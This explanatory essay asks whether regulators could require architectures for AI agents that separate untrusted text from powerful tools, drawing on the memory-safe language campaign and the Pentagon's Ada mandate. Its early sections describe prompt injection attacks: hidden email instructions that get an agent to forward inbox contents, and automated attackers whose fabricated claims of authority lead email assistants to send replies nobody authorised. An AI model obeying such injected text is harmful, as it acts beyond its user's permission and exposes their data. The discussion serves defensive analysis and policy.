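# Could regulators require particular architectures for AI agents, as they have pushed memory-safe languages?

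## What it would mean to require an architecture

An architecture requirement for AI agents would be a rule about how developers connect an agent's parts, covering which component reads text from strangers, which one can spend money or delete files, and what ordinary software runs between them. Governments already regulate the construction of buildings this way, and in recent years they have urged software makers to use programming languages that rule out a large class of memory errors. Whether this approach could work for AI agents depends partly on law and partly on how agents work.

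### How an agent acts

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. The term has no settled definition, which matters to anyone drafting a law. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes agents loosely enough to include almost any system that uses outside tools to pursue a user's goal. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, distinguish how much a system does without a person involved from how much it can see and affect. A program that scans new legislation day and night and posts summaries to an internal page has a great deal of autonomy but can do very little harm. A program that changes official records only when an official triggers each change has little autonomy but can do a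 great deal of harm. Safin and Balta put payments at the top of their scale of what an agent can affect, along with final submissions and changes to authoritative records, because these actions are hard to undo.

The AI model at the centre of an agent produces only text, so ordinary software must carry out any action it requests. Suppose a user asks an email assistant to answer a colleague's question about a meeting. A surrounding program, called the harness, assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a list of the available tools. The model then generates a tool call, a short piece of text in an agreed format that names a tool and its inputs. In this case, it is a request to open the latest message. The harness may check the call against a list of permissions, and runs it using the user's login. It then adds the result, the text of the colleague's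 email, to the end of the prompt and runs the model again. The next tool call might send a reply. The loop continues until the model generates a final answer instead of another call.

Every action the agent takes passes through ordinary code, which can block it. But everything the agent reads enters the same stream of text as its instructions.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection exploits this shared stream. The attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, so that the agent follows the attacker instead of its user. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, an email from an unknown sender contains hidden instructions to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them. The harness adds the email to the prompt, the model generates the tool calls that the email described, and the harness executes them with the user's access, so the attacker needs no password.

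Databases once had a problem that looks similar. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Engineers cured this with the parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models offer no place to apply such a cure. A model takes in one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next one. Developers can label untrusted passages or train the model to give them less weight, but the underlying mechanism still does not separate instructions from data. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that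 perfect prevention is impossible where a model represents instructions and data in the same mathematical space and nothing enforces a division between them.

The word "perfect" matters there, because the proof is compatible with failures becoming rare, as they fairly much have in standard tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for its GPT-5.6 Sol model, which failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat and 3.77% of those hidden in content that an agent processed. If the second rate held in practice, an attacker who sent fifty emails could expect about two to work.

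Rates like these also depend heavily on the attacker. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested an email assistant against a fixed set of attacks, which succeeded less than 1% of the time. When they used an automated attacker that kept revising its false claims about the situation, such as who had sent or authorised a request, the attacks' success rate rose to 96.7%.

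### Rules about wiring and rules about conduct

An agent's architecture is the way its developer connects the model, tools, data, permissions and checks. It does not include how the model was trained or how the layers of its neural network are arranged. A regulator worried about fraudulent payments could regulate behaviour, by writing "the agent must refuse malicious instructions", or architecture, by writing "untrusted text must not be able to trigger a payment". A developer might meet the architectural requirement by having the harness reject every payment call once untrusted text has entered the prompt, or by allowing payments only to recipients the user approved beforehand. An injection may still cause the model to request a fraudulent payment, but the payment will not go through.

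*Parallax* (2026) distinguishes the level of reasoning, where training and written instructions operate, from the level of execution. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, likewise aims only to govern what an agent may do, not what an attacker can get the model to say.

Some evidence suggests that controls work better at the execution level than in a model's instructions. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports tests on a system of six agents with written instructions to reject unauthorised requests. Four of the six still acted outside their role under at least one attack. When software outside the models enforced each agent's permissions, it stopped every attempt in the test suite to gain extra privileges. Six agents is a small sample, and the result was reported by the people who proposed the defence, but it is easy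 to see why the defence would work, since a hijacked model cannot use a tool that the outside software blocks.

A developer can also comply with a requirement on training and end up with a worse agent. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared an open model, LLaMA-3.3-70B, with a version that other researchers had trained to resist prompt injection. The user had asked only for a summary of some emails, but the emails falsely claimed that the assistant had authority to reply. The ordinary model sent a reply 54% of the time, and the specially trained version did so 88% of the time.

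Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also object to architectural rules, arguing informally that no fixed rule can stop all injection attacks without also blocking some legitimate requests. Suppose someone emails an agent to request a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. If the approval is real, the agent should act on it, but a rule that stops outside text from influencing payments would block the request whether the approval was real or forged. A payment rule therefore gives certainty about one action but prevents some useful work. It also covers only the actions its drafters thought to list. An injection that cannot move money might still corrupt the summary a person relies on when moving it.

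### Least privilege and privilege separation

The ideas behind such a rule go back to *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), which set out design principles that security engineers still use. The most important one for agents is least privilege, which means giving a component only the permissions its task needs. This limits the damage when a component fails, but does not make failure less likely.

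A mail server must accept messages from anyone on the internet and write to many users' private mailboxes. If one program does both jobs with full administrator rights, a single mistake in the code that interprets incoming messages can give an attacker control of the whole machine. Privilege separation reduces this risk by splitting the system so that the part exposed to untrusted input cannot itself take sensitive actions. One process with almost no rights receives each message and passes it through a narrow channel to a small, carefully written process that can reach the mailboxes. Modern web browsers make a similar split. The code that interprets a web page runs in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, networks and commands it can reach, and it must go through another process for anything more.

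Saltzer and Schroeder used "separation of privilege" to name the principle of requiring two independent keys to unlock something, as some bank vaults do. What they called a protected subsystem, a body of code and data that other programs can enter only at designated points, is closer to the modern idea of privilege separation. *Twin Agent* (2026), a paper on agent defences, traces privilege separation to later work by Provos and colleagues in 2003.

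David C passes on a simple version of this for agents, from an exchange between the software developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have only the powers its owner would give a stranger. The analogy with mail servers is imperfect because the exposed half of an agent often has to pass along meaning, whereas a mail server's passes along data in a fixed format, which the privileged half can store without acting on the contents. The refund email is an example of how hard it is to keep the meaning and remove the influence. Designs that separate planning from reading are attempts to deal with this.

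### Three kinds of rule

Scholars of regulation classify rules by what they require and what they leave to the regulated firm. A design rule prescribes how to build a product. A performance rule sets the required result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. A management-based rule requires the firm to assess its own risks, plan for them and document what it does.

Cars provide an example of the first two. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, quotes a US court's remark in a 1988 case that requiring a driver to be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring the vehicle to have lights. The first requirement is a performance rule and the second is a design rule. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002), a report on a workshop of regulators and researchers, treats design and performance as the ends of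 a spectrum. In its example, a regulator can require that vegetation beside railway tracks not become a fire hazard, or that it stay at least three feet from the track. Both are performance rules, but the three-foot rule leaves much less to argue about.

The rule "untrusted text must not be able to trigger a payment" sits somewhere in the middle of this spectrum. It limits how an agent's components can be connected without specifying the components themselves. A purer design rule would be "the component that reads email must run without access to the payment tool". That would be easier for an inspector to check, but more likely to become outdated as developers change their designs.

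Design rules work best when firms face the same stable problem and a known solution exists. Compliance is usually easy to see, and small firms may prefer being told what to do over paying to find out. But firms have to install the prescribed device even where it does little good, and they have less reason to look for a better one. Performance rules let each firm find the cheapest method and can accommodate new technology, and US policy has favoured them for decades. The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* notes that presidential orders since the early 1990s have directed agencies to specify objectives rather than methods wherever feasible. However, participants in the 2002 workshop acknowledged that hardly anyone had measured whether performance standards work better.

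Performance rules also work only if someone can measure performance. Coglianese and colleagues point out that a regulator can monitor a smokestack continuously but can only predict the chance of a rare catastrophe. Measuring resistance to prompt injection looks more like predicting a catastrophe. Before facing the automated attacker, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email assistant would have qualified for a certificate stating that it resists 99% of attacks.

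Food safety is the usual example of management-based regulation, a term that Coglianese and Lazer used in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) for what others had called enforced self-regulation. Food processors differ too much for one set of instructions to fit them all, so regulators require each to identify where contamination could enter its process and to plan controls there. This approach suits varied industries whose results are hard to measure. The persistent risk is that firms produce the paperwork without changing how they operate.

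Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that AI belongs in this category because AI systems are too varied and change too quickly for fixed designs, and because regulators know less about them than developers do. They also cite research linking management-based rules to lower toxic air pollution and fewer foodborne illnesses. This is a serious case against architecture requirements, but part of it concerns the variety of neural networks and training methods, which a rule about who can reach the payment tool would not restrict. Coglianese and Crum also concede that regulators can combine narrow prescriptive rules with management duties where a good practice is obvious enough. For example, a rule could require a chatbot to give a certain response, such as crisis line details, when someone asks about self-harm. Coglianese and colleagues had earlier suggested that design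 standards might be preferable where the risk is high and existing technology is known to work well. They also described how an equivalence clause can soften such standards by letting a builder depart from the prescribed design if they show that another performs comparably.

The dispute over agents thus narrows to whether separating untrusted text from powerful tools is a good practice of that settled sort.

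### How much force a rule carries

A government can put any of these rules into instruments of very different strength. From weakest to strongest:

1. Guidance is official advice, and ignoring it carries no direct penalty. David C's post belongs here, and its advice is already architectural: it urges developers to constrain an agent's actions with safeguards that do not rely on a language model.
2. A pledge is a company's public promise. Breaking it mainly costs reputation.
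3. A purchasing condition makes compliance the price of selling to the government. It binds only firms that want the business.
4. A standard cited in law leaves the technical detail to a specialist body, while the law gives legal weight to following it.
5. A statute imposes the duty directly on everyone within its scope, usually with penalties, and is slow to amend.

How legally binding an instrument is does not determine what kind of rule it contains. The European Union's AI Act is a statute, but Coglianese and Crum observe that its core requirement for high-risk systems is management-based, meaning that it requires a continuous process of finding and reducing risks. David C's post is more specific about design, though it has no legal force.

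### Feasible, checkable, robust

Three questions apply to every precedent and every proposed agent design. The first is whether the requirement is feasible. A requirement is feasible if developers have already built working products that meet it across the range of uses the rule would cover, and if the added expense and lost usefulness are small enough that exemptions stay rare. A research prototype that does well on a benchmark is some evidence of feasibility, but weaker evidence than a product people pay for.

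A requirement is checkable if an outsider with realistic access could tell a compliant agent from a non-compliant one, and if two competent inspectors would reach the same answer. A supplier's signature is not enough without evidence to support it, and neither is the presence of a security feature. The Frontier Model Forum notes that common protocols let users restrict an agent's tools, but that the protection depends on how carefully each developer implements it.

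The last question is whether the protection would still hold after a developer swaps in a much stronger model, and whether the rule leaves room for better designs. A check in the harness has an advantage because it does not depend on the model recognising an attack. But a more capable agent may reach the same result by a route the check does not cover, such as writing its own program to reach the bank's website. Or the restriction may hold but get in the way of more useful work each year. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept separating data from instructions for simple uses, but expect it to become a hindrance as agents take on work that requires acting on what other people tell them.

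## The campaign for memory-safe languages

Since 2022, security agencies in the United States and four allied countries have urged software makers to switch to memory-safe programming languages, which can prevent almost all memory errors, a common type of programming mistake. This is the closest precedent in software for an architecture requirement, because the agencies recommended how to build products as well as how secure they should be.

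### How a language prevents a memory error

Suppose a program sets aside eight bytes of memory, called a buffer, for a user's name, and the next byte records whether the user is an administrator, with zero meaning no. Someone submits a ten-byte name. A simple copying routine in the language C writes all ten bytes without checking how much room there is. The first eight fill the buffer, the ninth replaces the zero in the administrator byte, and the tenth overwrites whatever comes next. The program now treats the visitor as an administrator. In worse cases, the extra bytes replace the address of the next instruction the program will run, and the attacker can then run their own code.

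A memory-safe language records each buffer's length. The compiler, which translates source code into machine code, adds a check against that length before any write it cannot prove safe. If the buffer holds eight items, the ninth write fails the check and the program stops. The attacker may have crashed the program but has not gained administrator access.

Some memory errors, such as "use after free", need a different check. In a use after free, a program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it, when the memory may already hold something else. Java, Go and Python avoid this with a garbage collector, which reclaims memory only when nothing in the program refers to it. Rust, which Mozilla released in 2015, avoids it before the program runs. The Rust compiler tracks which part of the program owns each piece of data, and refuses to build a program that could use the data after its owner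 has released it.

The compiler applies these rules on every build, regardless of who wrote the code or how rushed they were. The alternative is to tell programmers to be careful. Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, was written in Zig, which leaves memory management to the programmer. According to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), Bun's developers ran a memory-error detector on every change and tested the program around the clock with generated inputs. Bugs still got through, including several uses of freed memory in a single release. The developers could have adopted a stricter style guide, but human reviewers would have had to enforce it. In ordinary Rust, many of the same mistakes stop the program from compiling.

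Agent developers have no equally routine tool that refuses to build an email assistant because its reading component can reach the payment tool.

### What the agencies asked for

The US National Security Agency opened the campaign in November 2022 with an information sheet recommending that organisations use memory-safe languages "when possible" and harden their other code with protective compiler and operating-system settings (NSA, 2022). The agency based its case on figures from Microsoft and Google, which had each attributed around 70% of their vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit) to memory errors.

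The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises American companies on security, then turned the recommendation into something a company could be seen to do. Lord, in *The Urgent Need for Memory Safety in Software Products*, suggested on the agency's behalf that companies publish a "memory safety roadmap". In December 2023 CISA and seven other agencies, from the US, Australia, Canada, Britain and New Zealand, made this a joint request. CISA's *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* (2023) addressed senior executives at every software manufacturer, and asked that the chief executive or another business leader sign the plan. A roadmap was to contain six things:

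1. Phases of work, with dates and outcomes.
2. A date after which the company would write new code only in a memory-safe language.
3. A plan for training developers.
4. A plan for handling outside libraries in C and C++.
5. Regular public updates.
6. A commitment to state publicly what type of coding error lay behind each disclosed vulnerability.

This combined two of the kinds of rule described in the previous section. The preference for certain languages was a design rule, and the roadmap was a management-based rule because each company would set its own priorities and dates.

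In February 2024, the White House Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) followed with a report for researchers and makers of software and hardware. ONCD (2024) said that the choice of language was the most powerful way for manufacturers to reduce memory errors, but conceded that a memory-safe language might not be feasible in some situations. Black notes in *Reliability in Building Blocks for Secure Software* that the report also backed memory-safe hardware and formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that code behaves as specified. ONCD asked researchers for better ways to measure software security, and ranked measuring it among the field's hardest open problems. That difficulty helps explain why the government recommended a way of building software instead of setting a required level of security.

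In October 2024, CISA and the FBI asked manufacturers to publish memory-safety roadmaps by 1 January 2026. They revised the guidance three months later, after 78 public comments, and set the deadline at the end of 2025, effectively the same date. CISA and FBI's *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025) advised against using C or C++ for new critical infrastructure product lines where a memory-safe alternative was readily available. It asked companies with existing products in those languages to publish a roadmap, giving priority to code that faces the network or handles cryptography. Products whose support would end before 2030 needed no roadmap.

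*Software Makers Encouraged to Stop Using C/C++ by 2026* (Crouse, 2024) reported on the first version, but its headline overstated what the agencies had asked for. The deadline was for publishing a plan, and a company could meet it while continuing to ship C++ for years.

A small edit in the revision also moved the advice from asking for a property, memory safety, towards prescribing a design. The October text recommended preventing memory errors "by using a memory safe language or hardware capabilities". The January text told manufacturers to develop new product lines in memory-safe languages and mentioned hardware controls as an interim measure.

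CISA and the NSA published a last joint guide in June 2025, which set no new deadline. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* encouraged organisations in academia, government and industry to review the guide and support adoption. ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?* quotes the guide's advice to recognise where other languages "remain practical necessities", such as in existing codebases and third-party libraries.

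None of this was binding. The 2025 *Bad Practices* calls the lack of a roadmap dangerous to national security, but says it "imposes no requirement" to avoid the practices it lists. *CISA updates bad practices guide for product security based on stakeholder input* (Livesay, 2025) reports that some industry stakeholders saw the list as a potential step toward making software makers legally liable. That could happen if legislators or courts treated the listed practices as evidence of negligence.

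So far the deadline has had no visible consequence. The agencies set up no register of roadmaps, gave nobody the job of reviewing them and attached no penalty to missing the date. There is no public count of how many manufacturers complied. Even a complete count would have revealed little about security, because a roadmap is a promise about future code. An inspector with access to a product's source code could have checked directly, and far more reliably, which language it was written in.

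### What happened in Android

The best evidence that changing languages works comes from Google's Android operating system. Memory errors caused 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024, according to Google. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. These figures cover C, C++, Java, Kotlin and Rust code from Google and outside contributors.

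Google reports that the number of memory vulnerabilities also fell, apart from a slight rise in 2023, so their share did not fall merely because other kinds of vulnerability became more common. It had counted 27 in 2024 by September and projected 36 for the full year. The comparison has no control group, though, and Google acknowledges that its work to make older code safer during the same years may have contributed to the decline.

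Google managed this while leaving most of the old code alone, which surprised many engineers. It worked because people find and fix vulnerabilities over time, so code that is otherwise unchanged gradually becomes safer. If the average vulnerability lasts L years, the fraction still present after t years is roughly e^(−t/L). With an average lifetime of 2.5 years, the figure Google used in a simulation, about 13.5% remain after five years. New code would then have about 7.4 times as many vulnerabilities per line as five-year-old code. Using the longer lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured in open-source projects in 2022, Google puts the ratio at 3.4.

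Most of the danger is therefore in new code. In the simulation, the code base doubles every six years and developers take ten years to move new work to memory-safe languages. The number of memory vulnerabilities falls sharply even though the total amount of unsafe code is still growing, because the unsafe code is getting older. One weakness in this argument is that the lifetimes cover only bugs that people found. If searching for bugs became much easier, people could find many more in old code.

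This result is attractive to regulators because a rule that covers only new products costs less and meets less resistance. It would not carry over neatly to AI agents, because prompt injection does not depend on a particular bug that someone eventually finds and patches. An agent that mixes a stranger's email with its instructions is about as exposed in its fifth year as in its first, so exempting old agents would leave a risk that does not fade by itself.

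Vander Stoep also reports that Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Google's historical figure for C and C++ is close to 1,000 per million. That is about a 5,000-fold difference, which Vander Stoep describes more cautiously as over 1,000-fold.

An estimate based on a single bug is uncertain, and researchers have had less time to search the Rust code because it is younger. But the gap is so large that the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were far off. If ten such bugs turned up in the same 5 million lines, Rust would still have 500 times fewer per line.

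The one bug, CVE-2025-48530, was a buffer overflow like the one in the example above. It occurred in CrabbyAVIF, a component written in Rust, inside a block marked "unsafe". Programmers use that keyword for operations the compiler cannot verify, such as accessing hardware directly or calling a C library. Google caught the error before it reached a public release. Even if the bug had been released, an overflow would have caused a crash and given an attacker nothing to exploit, because Android's memory allocator, which hands out memory to programs, had placed forbidden zones around the affected buffer. The allocator's protection is an older kind of defence, and this case is a reason to keep such defences after switching languages.

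Rust also seems to have made Android's developers more productive. Google had to undo medium-sized and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size. Rust changes also needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review. Vander Stoep compared only changes by Android's own platform developers, many of whom work in both languages, which makes the comparison better than one between different companies. But nobody assigned tasks to languages at random, and a change to an old, tangled C++ component may be more likely to go wrong than new Rust code for reasons unrelated to the language.

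### How much the government caused

Government pressure probably had very little to do with Android's move to memory-safe languages. Google says the Android team began moving new work to these languages around 2019 because managing memory vulnerabilities was becoming more costly and complicated. The NSA published its information sheet on memory safety three years later. The agencies seem to have mostly followed industry, building their case on figures from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla.

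There are small signs of influence in the opposite direction. When Google explained in November 2025 how it had secured file sharing between Android phones and iPhones, it mentioned that the NSA and CISA recognise Rust. Such an endorsement may well help an engineer argue for a new language inside a cautious company. Government money has had a clearer effect. According to *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps*, a British programme combined £70 million of public funds with £117 million from industry to develop processors that prevent memory errors, and Arm shipped a prototype in January 2022.

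Android's success is therefore good evidence that the technical change is feasible, but weak evidence that government urging causes it. Google had its own reasons to act, since it writes and repairs Android and is harmed when it fails. Many manufacturers are in a different position. Watson and colleagues (2025) argue in *It Is Time to Standardize Principles and Practices for Software Memory Safety* that most of the cost of memory errors falls on customers and the public, while buyers cannot easily recognise a safer product or ask for one. A vendor can truthfully say that its work matches industry practice and spend its engineers' time on features. If that is right, voluntary guidance will mostly influence companies already inclined to follow it, and a binding rule would matter most for the others.

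### What a change of language leaves unsolved

The first objection was the amount of existing code. When the NSA published its 2022 sheet, John Goodacre, who directed the British hardware programme, pointed out that people were using trillions of lines of C and C++. In ITPro's *Move away from memory-unsafe languages like C and C++, NSA urges*, he calls it impossible to consider rewriting them all. The Android data partly address this objection, because a company can get much of the benefit without a rewrite. But even new programs depend on old ones, since Java, JavaScript and Python programs run on software written largely in C or C++. CISA and its partners expected most developers to be mixing safe and unsafe code for the foreseeable future.

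Industrial control systems and small embedded devices are poor candidates for a switch to memory-safe languages because they have little memory, must respond within strict time limits and have fewer languages and tools available. A garbage collector can pause a program unpredictably, which may be harmless on a web server but unacceptable on factory equipment. A strict mandate would have needed exemptions for the kind of equipment that critical infrastructure depends on.

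About 4% of Android's Rust code is in "unsafe" blocks. Vander Stoep considers banning these blocks unworkable, since an operating system has to communicate with hardware. Google's data suggest that a line of unsafe Rust is considerably less likely to contain a memory bug than a line of C or C++. Vander Stoep says the likely reasons include that the keyword leaves most of Rust's checks on and that reviewers look harder at the code it marks.

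The keyword also makes inspection easier, because anyone with the source code can search for "unsafe" and list every place where the programmer has opted out of the guarantee. A rule for agents might also have exceptions, such as letting the email-reading component make payments in special cases. That rule would be much easier to enforce if developers had to mark each exception in a similarly searchable way.

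Memory-safe languages also don't prevent flaws unrelated to memory. A Java program can be as vulnerable to SQL injection as a C program, and the 2025 *Bad Practices* addresses that problem separately by recommending parameterised queries. Prompt injection would also remain, because a harness written in flawless Rust would still execute a payment call that a malicious email had induced. The campaign succeeded technically because it targeted one well-understood class of error, and a rule for agents would need a similarly narrow target.

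Hardware can also provide memory safety. Arm's Memory Tagging Extension tags each piece of memory that a program requests, and the processor raises an error if a later access carries the wrong tag. CISA and its partners cite Arm's estimate that this slows programs by 1 to 2%. CHERI, a research project of SRI International and the University of Cambridge, adds features to the processor that protect programs in C and C++, so a company could keep much of its existing code. A rule requiring Rust would have excluded CHERI, even for products where CHERI worked better.

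### Standardising the property

To get around this, Watson and colleagues, twenty-one researchers from universities and industry, want standards bodies to define memory safety without reference to any technology. A buyer or regulator could then require "strong memory safety" and accept either Rust or CHERI. A supplier might also use formal proof, or compartmentalisation, which confines each part of a program so that a successful attack on one part does not spread.

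The word "strong" excludes defences that work only most of the time. Many current protections depend on a secret, such as a random arrangement of memory, which an attacker may guess or trick the program into revealing. Watson and colleagues place memory tagging in this group. They class CHERI as deterministic, meaning that it stops a defined class of error every time. They would let a standard recognise weaker protections as lower levels. One of their sample rules would give smartphone makers five years to install partial protections across the operating system and its network-facing apps, and fifteen years to reach strong memory safety. Another would require strong memory safety in all network equipment shipped after 2034.

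Much of the work on the standard would be defining when unsafe Rust is acceptable, how to assess a product that combines safe and unsafe components, and what a testing laboratory should examine. Watson and colleagues argue that until these points are clearly defined, it will be harder to require memory safety through purchasing, regulation or liability. They expect it to take until the end of 2037 for nearly all new security-critical systems to have deterministic protection, with ordinary products following over the next decade.

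This is a promising model for agents. A rule that untrusted text must not be able to trigger a payment also requires a property of the system, so an inspector could examine the mechanism that enforces it without estimating how often attacks succeed. The distinction between deterministic and probabilistic protection also applies to agents. Training a model to resist malicious instructions is probabilistic, while blocking payment calls in the harness is deterministic, at least for payments that go through the harness.

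The missing definitions would be harder to write for agents than for memory safety. Writing to the ninth byte of an eight-byte buffer is an error on any computer. A standard for agents would have to settle matters of judgement by convention, such as whether an email forwarded by a colleague counts as untrusted text, and whether a summary of that email has "triggered" a payment it later influences.

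### What AI does to the cost of rewriting

Until recently, the strongest objection to the campaign was the cost of rewriting existing code. Sumner's account of Bun suggests that AI has weakened this objection considerably. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. Sumner estimates that rewriting it by hand would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year, with no time for other improvements, and says the team would never have done it. In May 2026 he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate the whole program into Rust in 11 days. Model usage cost about $165,000 at list prices, or roughly 31 cents a line.

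The method mattered as much as the model. Sumner first worked with Claude to write a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust, and had the models work out how long each piece of data needed to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel on all 1,448 files. Two more copies reviewed each piece of code, with instructions to look for reasons it was wrong. The first complete draft did not work. At one stage the compiler listed about 16,000 errors, which the models divided among themselves and fixed. They then fixed failing tests until the entire suite passed on six combinations of operating system and processor.

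The port introduced 19 known bugs in things that had worked before. Sumner reports that the team has fixed all of them, and that the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one and runs 2 to 5% faster in benchmarks. One of the 19 shows the benefit of Rust's checks. The port had carried over an old counting mistake that could make the program write just past the end of a list, and a separate translation error made real projects run into it. Rust stopped the program before it could write there. The old version, as built for Mac and Linux, had no such check and would have written into the neighbouring memory.

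The guarantee is still partial. About 4% of the new Rust code sits in unsafe blocks, and Bun still depends on large C and C++ libraries, including the engine that runs JavaScript. One of the bugs that the reviewing models caught had passed the compiler's checks. The Rust code released memory that a C library was still using, and the compiler could not detect this because it does not check C code.

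Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, so the company had a strong incentive to publicise a success. Willison (2026) provides some outside confirmation that the Rust version of Bun is in use. He inspected a copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and found a version of Bun newer than any public release, which is consistent with Sumner's statement that Claude Code had moved to the Rust version in June.

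Bun was also an unusually good candidate for translation. Its tests are written in TypeScript, so the same tests, which make more than a million checks, could run against both the old and new programs. A manufacturer with a thirty-year-old control system and few tests would have no comparable way to check whether a translation was faithful. Writing the missing tests might now take more work than the translation itself.

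A judgement about feasibility can go out of date quickly. In 2023 it was reasonable to ask manufacturers only for a plan. Today a regulator could ask a company with a well-tested product to rewrite at least its most exposed components in a memory-safe language. It could not ask for everything to be rewritten, because at Bun's cost per line, a trillion lines would cost about $310 billion before paying anyone to check the results. The agencies' advice to begin with code that faces the network or handles cryptography therefore remains sensible.

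## The Pentagon's Ada requirement, 1983 to 1997

In 1983 the US Department of Defense required its projects to write new mission-critical software in Ada, a programming language it had commissioned, and it later extended the rule to nearly all its software. The agencies in the memory-safety campaign could only urge companies to change languages, whereas the Pentagon was paying for the software and, from 1991, also had the backing of an act of Congress. Yet by 1994 Ada made up no more than a third of the code in its major weapon systems.

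### Why the Pentagon wanted one language

The total cost of the Pentagon's computer systems rose 51% between 1968 and 1973, even though hardware was getting much cheaper. According to the National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997), a review the Pentagon requested, one visible cause was the number of programming languages in use. Some were unique to one project or contractor, so often only the company that had built a system could maintain it. Nobody could afford to develop good tools for so many languages, and programmers could not easily move between projects.

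By the usual estimate, defence systems used at least 450 general-purpose languages and dialects. Hook, Brykczynski and colleagues (1995), in *A Survey of Computer Programming Languages*, traced this figure to a 1970s paper by David Fisher, an adviser to the group that set the requirements for Ada. Fisher could not recall anyone making a systematic count. Congress's auditors put the number at over 300, which would have caused much the same problems.

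In 1975 the Pentagon set out to define one programming language for embedded computers, those built into a larger system such as a missile. It found that no existing language met its requirements, so it held a design competition and in 1979 chose the entry from Jean Ichbiah's team at Cii-Honeywell Bull, which became Ada. Ada's compiler can reject a program that supplies an altitude where a speed is needed, even though both are numbers. Ada programs also check array limits as they run, much as programs in today's memory-safe languages do. Ada separates a component's interface from its inner workings, so contractors can confirm that their parts fit together before anyone has written the code inside them.

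### From a memorandum to an act of Congress

Under Secretary Richard DeLauer imposed the first requirement in a June 1983 memorandum. It covered mission-critical projects entering advanced development from January 1984 or full-scale engineering from that July. The memorandum put a draft policy into immediate effect, but the Pentagon never finalised the draft, according to GAO's *Status, Costs, and Issues Associated With Defense's Implementation of Ada* (1989). Many new contracts still went to projects using other languages.

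A firmer rule followed in April 1987. The Department of Defense's *Computer Programming Language Policy* (1987), Directive 3405.1, required Ada for weapons, intelligence, and command and control. All other software had to be in Ada too, unless another approved language would cost less over the system's life. The approved list had nine alternatives, including Fortran and Cobol but not C. Older systems could keep their languages until an upgrade redesigned or added more than a third of the software. Commercial products that the Pentagon neither modified nor maintained were exempt.

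Congress thought the change was still too slow. In 1990 it passed a one-sentence provision requiring all Pentagon software to be in Ada from June 1991 "where cost effective", unless a designated official granted an exemption. The law had some effect. GAO's *Defense Policies and Plans for Implementing Ada* (1991) reports that the Navy, which had required Ada only in weapon systems, extended the rule to its information systems. But the provision gave no method for measuring cost-effectiveness. In *Legislative Mandate for Ada*, a post to an online discussion group, Feldman (1990) invited readers to debate how big a loophole that left.

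### How waivers worked, and why they failed

A project manager who wanted to use another language had to apply for a waiver. The application had to analyze the system's lifetime costs and the risks to performance and schedule. It went to the head of acquisition for the Army, Navy or Air Force, or to an assistant secretary of defense, and each waiver covered only one system or subsystem. These officials considered the language separately from the project's other design decisions. The National Research Council read the policy as limiting even successful applicants to a list of approved languages, which ruled out C. A waiver was therefore much narrower than an equivalence clause.

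Few projects applied for waivers. Between 1984 and 1987, the Air Force received five requests for major programs and approved them all, while the Army approved four out of ten. The Navy received 43 requests between 1985 and 1987 and had approved 23 by July 1988, with most of the others still pending. From 1992 until the council's review, the three services granted 31 waivers, three by the Army and 14 each by the Navy and Air Force.

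Ada was less widely used than one would expect from those 31 waivers. Hook and colleagues' 1994 survey of major weapon systems found 148 million lines in third-generation languages, a class that includes Ada, C and Fortran. Ada accounted for 33% of those lines and C for 22%, although C had never been an approved language. Some of the C may have been older than the 1987 directive, but the council still concluded that weapon systems alone should have produced far more waivers, and that many projects had ignored or manipulated the process.

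Managers feared that asking for a waiver would reflect badly on them. This fear was largely mistaken, since officials granted most requests, but it led some managers to use Ada where it was a poor choice. For example, projects often passed over useful tools for building graphical interfaces because the tools did not produce Ada code.

The officials who granted waivers could handle a few requests a year, but the council found that they lacked the capacity and expertise to review as many as full compliance would have brought. The waiver system therefore kept working only because so many projects broke the rule. The Pentagon had long lacked good career paths for software specialists, and cutbacks in the early 1990s seem to have pushed many of them into industry.

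The process also handled mixed systems badly. The council describes a project with new flight software, a simulator based on existing C code, and test equipment combining old and new components in several languages. Using Ada for the flight software and other languages for the rest might have been sensible, but the policy encouraged the manager to write everything in Ada or seek a waiver for everything.

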